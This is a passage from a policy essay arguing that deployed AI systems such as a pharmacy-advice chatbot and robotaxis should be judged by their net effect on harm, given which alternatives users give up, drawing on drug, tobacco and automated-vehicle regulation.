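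Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, illustrates why an evaluation should continue after release. Its maker had tested it on about 3,000 patients and found few serious problems. After launch, many more people began taking it and severe bowel complications increased sharply, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Understanding the Benefits and Risks of Pharmaceuticals* (2007). The maker withdrew it in 2000, and the FDA allowed it back two years later with tighter limits on its use.

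Counting injuries would be too slow a way to evaluate the medicines chatbot. With 12 expected in a year, chance could easily produce anything from 6 to 19, so the health service could not distinguish the central case from the high one. It can learn faster by having pharmacists check a random sample of the chatbot's answers and by asking users what they would otherwise have done. Surveying the users who asked 400 randomly chosen questions would show what share of questions would otherwise have gone to a pharmacist, to within about 5 percentage points.

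At 12 injuries per 100,000 questions, the chatbot raises total harm when more than 65 percent of its users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist. The health service might start a review at 50 percent, which is the break-even point if the chatbot turns out to cause 15 injuries per 100,000. It should also review the chatbot after a major update or if pharmacies begin to close, because either would change the figures in the table.

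### What current guidance asks for

Guidance on automated vehicles has become quite detailed about measuring harm per mile. In *RAVE checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), a group that included people from Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities, give fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash records of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. These include matching the units of the two records, dealing with differences in crash reporting and stating the main sources of uncertainty. For example, they advise against comparing a count of crashes with a count of vehicles in crashes, since the second rate is about 1.8 times the first in the United States. Some of the disputes described earlier arose from these problems.

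None of the fifteen recommendations addresses which trips the vehicles replaced or whether passengers would have traveled at all, so a study could follow every one without showing whether total injuries rose or fell. The checklist does require researchers to state a specific question and the limits of their study. A paper that reports only that the vehicles have fewer crashes per mile than local drivers would therefore be accurate, but a city would need more information to decide whether to license the fleet.

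*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Scanlon, Kusano and three other Waymo researchers, divides the questions people ask about these vehicles into two kinds. The first compares them with driving as it is now, and the second with what society expects of the technology, such as driving at least as well as a sober person. Both are about driving, so neither accounts for passengers who switch from the train to an automated vehicle.

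The paper also urges companies to publish their mileage, which federal crash reports omit, and mentions an international standard being prepared. That standard could add a sixteenth item requiring researchers either to estimate what the trips replaced or to state that their result assumes every trip replaced a drive.

General AI guidance has the same gap. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks three kinds of evidence about deployed systems. Routine monitoring shows what a system is doing, incident reports reveal safety problems, and comparisons that account for the amount of use give the strongest evidence of relative safety. The paper warns against using data collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim. By that principle, a low crash rate per mile is good evidence of how safely a system drives but weak evidence about total harm.

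In its 2023 risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organizations to consider alternatives that don't use AI. That helps with the second step of the procedure, but an organization can list the alternatives without estimating how many users each one would lose to the AI system. Assessments of marginal risk likewise compare an AI model with existing tools, usually without measuring who would have used those tools. Britain's draft principles for automated vehicles come closer to accounting for displacement, because under them the government will monitor whether roads are safer than they would otherwise have been.

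### Changing the mix

If a system raises total harm, its developer or a regulator may be able to change who uses it, as Glas did with its age lock, instead of withdrawing it.

The health service could limit the medicines chatbot to nighttime. Suppose the share of questions that would have gone to a pharmacist is 30 percent by day and 5 percent by night in the low case, and 80 and 30 percent in the high case. The yearly change in injuries would then be:

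| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 12 fewer | 5 fewer | 2 more |
| Nights only | 6 fewer | 4.4 fewer | 1.6 fewer |

Closing the chatbot by day sacrifices little in the central case and changes the result in the high case to a small benefit. But it halves the benefit in the low case, so the health service might first open the chatbot only at night, then extend the hours if the monitoring results are good. Vital City's proposal to start robotaxis far from the subway would work similarly.

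Routing to a human is more selective. Suppose that a tenth of the questions cause half of the chatbot's 12 injuries, and that pharmacists would cause only 2 if they answered those difficult questions instead. Transferring those questions would reduce the total from 12 to 8. This works only if a pharmacist is available. Many people give up when they have to wait, as the abandoned calls to England's NHS 111 line show, and some of them may then take the medicine without advice.

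A fee is cruder because it also discourages people the system would have helped. By the earlier figures for injury crashes, a passenger who moves from a private car to a robotaxi prevents 0.68 units of harm per trip, while one who moves from transit adds 0.27. A fee on robotaxi trips therefore reduces total harm only if it keeps more than about 2.5 passengers on transit for each one it sends back to driving. A daytime fee on trips that run alongside a subway line might meet that threshold, but the same fee outside bars at two in the morning would probably increase harm. Rewards, such as Waymo's credits for rides to stations, need a similar check on who claims them.

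### Objections to counting displacement

A developer that leaves out the displacement mix because forecasts of people's behavior are often wrong is still making a forecast. If the health service compared its chatbot only with web search, it would in effect assume that every user would otherwise have searched the web. It would then predict 8 fewer injuries instead of 5 in the central case, and 5 fewer instead of 2 more in the high case. Reporting a range would at least show how uncertain the forecast is.

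The objection is stronger against a regulator that would refuse every system without a precise forecast. The e-cigarette dispute shows how much can depend on the evidence a regulator demands. A regulator could reasonably ask for less evidence when the break-even share is low. A rough survey can be enough for a robotaxi that breaks even when only 20 percent of its trips replace driving, but the operator should have to provide much better data if the break-even share is 80 percent.

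An evaluation of total harm is meant to predict what will happen if a system is deployed, regardless of who is at fault. Developers can argue that they are not responsible for what users choose to give up, and it may be unfair to blame a company if its chatbot states its limits clearly and an adult still decides not to call a pharmacist. A health service has to plan for any resulting injuries either way. Developers also influence the choice through prices, advertising and design, and they bear more responsibility when they advertise a system as a replacement for a professional.

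Another complaint is that regulators don't apply this test to most other products. Konnoth notes in *Drugs’ Other Adverse-Effects* that the FDA does not systematically consider how a drug changes patients' behavior or affects other people. He cites the argument that a drug to prevent HIV has led some people to stop using condoms. Even the tobacco test applies only to new products, so cigarettes on sale by February 2007 can stay on the market without passing it.

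That exemption points to a serious problem with testing only new products. As in the British debate over delaying automated vehicles, a strict test can raise total harm by keeping a safer product off the market, so a regulator should also count the harm of delay and refusal. For AI, it makes sense to reserve the full procedure for systems with many users and a doubtful margin of safety, since a small tool that is clearly safer than every alternative doesn't need it.

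Counting only harm also leaves out the value of new trips and new access. In the high case, the chatbot causes two additional injuries a year, but 60,000 questions no longer need a pharmacist. If each saves the user 20 minutes, that is 20,000 hours, and some people might reasonably think the exchange worthwhile. The evaluator should report such benefits next to the change in harm instead of subtracting one from the other, because people will disagree about how to weigh them. It also matters whether the people who are hurt are the ones who benefit, since a user can accept a small risk in return for convenience, but a pedestrian hit by a drowsy driver did not agree to the risk.

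Finally, a developer that chooses the alternatives can pick ones that make its system look good. Comparators are already disputed in tobacco regulation. In its guidance, the FDA asks for information about other products in the same category, since users may switch among them. Tobacco researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, object that the agency doesn't justify this. If an e-cigarette maker compared its product only with other e-cigarettes, it would leave out teenagers who would not otherwise have used any.

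Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend that companies publish their benchmarks before their vehicles have driven many miles, so that outside experts can criticize the benchmarks and nobody can pick a favorable one after seeing the results. But a benchmark published early can still be the wrong one. If a robotaxi company commits in advance to a comparison with all human drivers, the comparison still ignores riders who would otherwise have taken the bus. The regulator, or a researcher the company doesn't pay, should therefore list the alternatives, and the company should publish enough data for others to recalculate the result with a different mix of them.
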